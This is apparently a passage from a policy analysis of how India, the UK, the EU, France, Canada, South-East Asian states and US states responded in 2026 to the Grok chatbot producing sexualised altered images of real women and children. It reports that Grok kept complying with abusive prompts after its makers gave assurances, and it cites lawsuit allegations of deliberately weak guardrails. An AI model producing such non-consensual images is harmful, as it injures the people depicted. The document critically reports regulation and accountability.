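The largest legal change came on 10 February, when the government amended the IT Rules to explicitly cover AI-made content, which the rules call "synthetically generated information". Platforms must label such content. They now have three hours instead of 36 to remove unlawful material after an official order, and two hours instead of 24 to act on a complaint about intimate images.

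The ministry had published the draft amendment in October 2025, two months before the surge, so the proposal did not begin as a response to Grok. The Grok images may still have influenced the final text, since Deshpande and Anam described the government in January as still deliberating on the draft. Sinha writes that the government had notified the rules in November 2025, which is wrong.

The draft centred on labelling, which would have done almost nothing for the women whose pictures users altered. A label helps when an image might deceive someone. In this case the altered images themselves caused the harm, and everyone in the thread could already see that @Grok had made them.

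The shorter deadline for intimate images is more useful. In the bikini example, the woman could demand that X act within two hours of her complaint, before the picture spread as far, though she would still have to find it first. The amendment also requires platforms to take reasonable technical measures against unlawful AI-made content, according to IANS. This requirement is closer to what the ministry wanted from X in January because it concerns prevention.

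### The warning to Meta

In August 2026 the ministry made the same threat to Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It told the company that safe harbour would not protect anyone involved in child sexual abuse material violations, and that its moderation had to take more account of India's languages and culture, according to The New Indian Express' *‘Safe harbour won’t cover CSAM violations’* (2026). The ministry had a stronger case here than it did over most of the Grok pictures, which showed adults.

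The dispute again moved into private talks. Ministry sources in *India tells Meta* (Singh, 2026) said that Meta had taken concrete steps and explained how its algorithms and moderation worked, but that they wanted more progress. They said they were seeking practical improvement rather than confrontation. As with X, the evidence that government pressure had worked came from unnamed government officials.

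Relations with X remained tense in August over a separate matter, government takedown requests. Musk had announced that X would show users more about these requests, including which government had made them and why. On 18 August, a senior ministry official responded that X would have to comply with Indian law, according to PTI's *They’ll have to comply with Indian law* (2026).

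## How other governments acted on the same images

India was one of the first governments to act on the Grok images. French ministers reported the images to prosecutors on 2 January, the same day as India's notice, and within a month other governments had blocked Grok, opened investigations or summoned X's local staff. Of the authorities in the table, only Canada's Privacy Commissioner had published a finding against X or xAI by 5 December 2026. None of them appears to have fined either company over the images.

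| Country | Legal tool | Target | Result by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Ministry letter, 2 January | X | Reply on 7 January; officials later spoke of 3,500 blocked items and 600 deleted accounts |
| Japan | Request and written questions, 9 January | X's Japanese subsidiary | No reply by 16 January |
| Indonesia | Block, 10 January | Grok | Block ended 1 February |
| Malaysia | Block, 11 January | Grok | Block ended 23 January |
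| Philippines | Block, 16 January | Grok | Block ended 21 January |
| UK | Online safety investigation, 12 January | X | Open, no finding |
| EU | Digital Services Act investigation, 26 January | X | Open, no finding |
| UK and Ireland | Data protection investigations, February | X; in the UK also xAI | No public finding |
| Canada | Privacy investigation | X and xAI | Finding of a breach, June |
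| France | Criminal inquiry | X, xAI, Musk and X's former chief executive | Investigating judges in charge since May |
| US states | Investigations and lawsuits | xAI, X and SpaceX | Virginia and Oregon sued in November |

### Blocks in South-East Asia and a request in Japan

On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia's communications regulator suspended access the next day. The Philippines followed on 16 January, citing its laws on child pornography and cybercrime, even though X had announced its limits on editing pictures of real people two days earlier. All three governments blocked the chatbot but left X available.

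The Philippines lifted its block after five days, once xAI had committed to removing certain tools that raised child safety concerns. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X announced further safeguards, and Indonesia did so on 1 February after receiving assurances from X.

Blocking was the fastest method, and it put pressure on the company without requiring proof of a breach in court. But it also cut off every lawful use of Grok, and governments lifted their blocks on the basis of the company's assurances. Two days after Indonesia lifted its block, Reuters published the tests in which Grok had still complied with most of its reporters' abusive prompts. Those tests give reason to doubt the assurances, though they do not show that xAI broke its promise to the Philippines, which concerned particular tools. A block on Grok's own website and app would also leave the @Grok account on X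 available. India could not easily have used the same method because its formal blocking power does not cover obscenity.

Japan came closest to India's approach. On 9 January the Cabinet Office summoned representatives of X's Japanese subsidiary, asked for improvements and handed over written questions. It suggested it might issue administrative guidance, which is non-binding, under the AI Promotion Act if nothing improved. The Act contains no explicit penalties for misusing AI or for ignoring the government. On 16 January the minister Kimi Onoda disclosed the meeting and said X had not yet replied.

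X answered the Indian ministry by the extended deadline. India's threat to X's safe harbour was legally uncertain, but it may explain why X responded differently to India and Japan, because Japan had nothing similar to threaten. Two cases are too few to be confident, and X may have answered Japan later.

### Investigations of X as a platform

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, also set X a short deadline, contacting the company on 5 January and giving it until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. X met the deadline, and on 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering it, and remove it swiftly once they know of it. Intimate image abuse and child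 sexual abuse material are among the Act's priority categories. When X announced new limits on Grok, Ofcom called them a "welcome development" but kept the case open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

In February, Ofcom also announced an audit of X and Grok on X, in which its researchers would use accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Indian ministry had asked X to describe Grok's safeguards in writing and does not appear to have tested them itself.

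The British case has moved slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists it as open. Ofcom had found that some X users could reach pornography without proving they were adults, a problem not directly related to the Grok reports. X fixed this at once, and Ofcom set aside the child-protection part of the case to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom must still issue provisional findings and let X respond before it can decide the case. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

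On 3 February, Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation. It warned that British law restricts action against standalone chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Deshpande and Anam had identified much the same gap in India.

Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, but this power is hard to use in an emergency. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, explained in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that the regulator can start the court process only while a site is still in breach. Even an interim order needs nearly as much evidence as a full one. X could therefore remove the threat of a block by fixing its service, although it might still be fined for what had already happened. Griffiths suggested that the committee consider a new power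 to require a company to take interim action in urgent cases, with suitable limits and safeguards. The Indian ministry tried to do something close to this by letter, without a clear power or those safeguards.

The investigation that the European Commission opened on 26 January looks more closely at how X prepared for Grok. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), very large platforms must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content and gender-based violence. The Commission will examine whether X did this for Grok. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it will also examine whether X did a separate risk assessment before deploying Grok's functions and sent the Commission the report. EU law therefore already requires large platforms to do something like the pre-release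 checks that Deshpande and Anam wanted in India.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or a system related to it. If the Commission agrees, X will find it harder in Europe to argue that Grok is somebody else's product, the argument that might have helped it most in India. Vergnolle still described the investigation as pending on 3 December.

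### Privacy law and the person in the photograph

Under data protection law, a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, so a company needs a lawful basis to alter it. Data protection authorities could therefore start by asking whether the company had that basis, rather than how explicit the picture was. This avoids much of the difficulty of applying Indian obscenity law to bikini pictures.

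Britain's Information Commissioner's Office opened investigations into X and xAI on 3 February. Unlike Ofcom, it could investigate the developer as well as the platform. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an investigation into X the same month under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. It is examining whether X had a lawful basis for processing people's data, built data protection into the product's design, and assessed the risks beforehand.

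The Canadian case was the first to produce a result. In June the Privacy Commissioner found that the companies had violated federal privacy law through Grok's image generation. That law relies mainly on consent, a word that does not appear in the Indian notice. The Commissioner cannot fine a company under it, but he can make recommendations and, if necessary, take the matter to the Federal Court. India had no working equivalent of this law in January 2026, because the main duties in its 2023 data protection law had not yet taken effect.

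### The criminal inquiry in France

The ministers who wrote to French prosecutors on 2 January called the content "manifestly illegal" and asked regulators to check whether X was complying with the DSA. Paris prosecutors were already investigating X over alleged abuse of algorithms and fraudulent extraction of data, and they widened the inquiry to cover the deepfakes. On 3 February they searched X's Paris offices with a police cybercrime unit and Europol, the EU's police agency. They summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, for questioning on 20 April. Musk did not appear, and the prosecutors said his absence would not stop the investigation.

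On 7 May the prosecutors passed the case to investigating judges. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that the prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp., xAI and the two companies' parent under formal investigation. In French law, formal investigation means that judges consider the evidence serious enough to treat someone as a suspect, but it is not a finding of guilt. If the suspects do not appear, a judge can issue a warrant that also places them under formal investigation. The suspected offences include complicity in distributing child pornography and the creation of sexual deepfakes.

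Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, was still calling for Musk to face formal investigation in a book due out in September, according to *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026). The judges had therefore probably not taken that step by late August. Vergnolle also cites a March report in Le Monde that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. That allegation would be far more serious than the Indian ministry's complaint about poor safeguards, and harder to prove.

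France is the only country in the table whose authorities have tried to hold Musk personally responsible. India's notice warned of action against X's "responsible officers", but it went to a compliance officer in India.

### American states and private plaintiffs

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of xAI on 14 January, the day X announced its editing ban. Attorneys general from 35 states and territories also sent the company a joint letter about the images. California's investigation does not appear to have led to a settlement or a judgment.

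Virginia and Oregon sued X Corp. and its owner, SpaceX, in November, but no court has yet ruled on their allegations. Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), a summary of a Wired article, describes the main ones. The states say that Grok's makers ignored the industry's safety standards and deliberately kept its guardrails weak to attract users to a product that lagged behind its rivals. According to the complaints, safety instructions called for a presumption of good faith and stated that the words "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor. The states also allege that xAI sent tens of thousands of incomplete reports to the national centre that handles suspected child abuse material, and that the centre could not act on 90% of them.

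Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January after Grok users made sexualised images from her photographs, including one of her as a child. In March, three Tennessee teenagers sued over abuse images that a Grok user had made from pictures of them. They want damages and an immediate order to stop Grok from producing such images. The city of Baltimore has also sued. In Britain, Jess Asato, a Labour member of Parliament, brought a claim in June for misuse of private information.

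The state complaints treat Grok as a badly designed product, for a good legal reason. American law, like India's, protects platforms from most liability for what other people post, but that protection may not cover claims about how a company built its own chatbot. The Indian ministry also addressed Grok's design when it ordered a review of the chatbot's guardrails, but it tied the demand to X's duties as a host.

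These cases may also cost more than the regulators' actions have so far. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that SpaceX, in its stock market listing documents, estimated the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million. The estimate dates from June, before Virginia and Oregon sued.

### New offences and the EU ban

Several governments also changed the law. In 2025 the British Parliament had passed a law making it an offence to use AI to create intimate images without consent, and on 12 January the government said it would bring the offence into force that week. It also planned to ban nudification tools, so that the law would reach the people who supply the software as well as those who make the images.

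Existing criminal law could also apply to users. By 3 March the Irish police had 244 investigations connected with Grok images, about half of them into child sexual abuse material. In July xAI sued a user, accusing him of getting around Grok's guardrails, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026).

To address the bikini pictures, Canadian legislators amended Bill C-16, a criminal justice bill, in April so that its offence would cover AI-generated and "nearly nude" images. They voted down a further proposal to include sexualised or humiliating pictures, such as those showing a woman in a transparent swimsuit or covered in blood, both of which users had asked Grok to make.

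EU negotiators agreed on 7 May to ban AI systems that generate sexualised deepfakes. AFP's *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) links the decision to the outrage over Grok. The European Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the ban took effect on 2 December. It covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, as well as realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activities without their explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

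Grok could stay on the European market despite the ban. The European Parliament's *AI Act* explains that providers can still offer an image generator if it has adequate technical safeguards. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples and names national market surveillance authorities as the main enforcers. These authorities could compare Grok with the competing systems that refused Reuters' prompts.

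The European ban is based on consent, as Deshpande and Anam had wanted for India. But it may not cover much of the January trend. A picture of a woman in a bikini arguably shows neither her intimate parts nor sexually explicit activity, so the EU has probably left open the gap that Canadian legislators tried to close.

Governments also differ in how quickly they require platforms to remove an image. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that new British and American rules require removal within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. India's two-hour limit is by far the strictest, but it too depends on the woman finding the image. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

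### Censorship, retaliation and the other apps

On 9 January the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said he had asked for all options to be considered, which raised the possibility of a ban on X. Musk replied the next day that Starmer's government was fascist and wanted "any excuse for censorship". Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the US House of Representatives, called for sanctions against Britain if it banned X. Canada's AI minister said on 10 January that his country was not considering a ban.

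The charge of censorship would have been hard to dismiss if Britain had blocked all of X, because millions of people use it for lawful speech. The charge is much weaker against the investigations. According to Advanced Television's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, Ofcom says it judges whether platforms have taken appropriate steps against illegal content and does not tell them which posts or accounts to take down. Such duties can still lead a cautious company to remove lawful posts. The Indian notice is more open to the objection because it demands removals and its terms on nudity are sweeping. American states have also sued over the same images, so it is difficult to describe the whole response as foreign hostility to an American company.

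The United States has put pressure on Europe, though the effect on the Grok case is unclear. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X's court challenge to a separate EU fine of €120 million, imposed in late 2025 partly over X's blue checkmarks. The Commission said it would defend the fine (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Vergnolle fears that such pressure will weaken enforcement, and argues that if the Commission cannot act firmly over child abuse material, it will struggle with more contested content. But the slow pace of the Grok investigation does not in itself show that the Commission has given way, since the case behind the €120 million fine took two years.

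Another objection is that action against Grok does little when other tools offer the same function. Jaruszewski (2026), in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes*, doubted on 7 January that legal consequences for Musk would stop the wider trend. Shultz and colleagues have since provided some evidence by searching 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography, but this total includes search listings for pages whose content may never have existed. They found live manipulated images of only eight members, all women. They argue that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites, while the EU's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms. They want app stores, payment providers and web hosts to share responsibility.

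This is a good argument against relying on a block of one app, but a weaker one against acting on Grok at all. People have to look for specialist sites, whereas @Grok had put its pictures under the woman's own post. Some users will have moved to other tools, including Grok's own website, but strangers were no longer publishing the results in women's replies on the same scale.

Vergnolle, by contrast, questions whether it is better for the EU to add a ban on nudification tools than to enforce its existing rules vigorously, since X already had a duty to assess Grok's risks before the first of these images appeared. The two approaches can complement each other, because the DSA applies to large platforms and the new ban can also reach a small developer with no social network. But her doubt is reasonable while the Commission has not decided its case against X.
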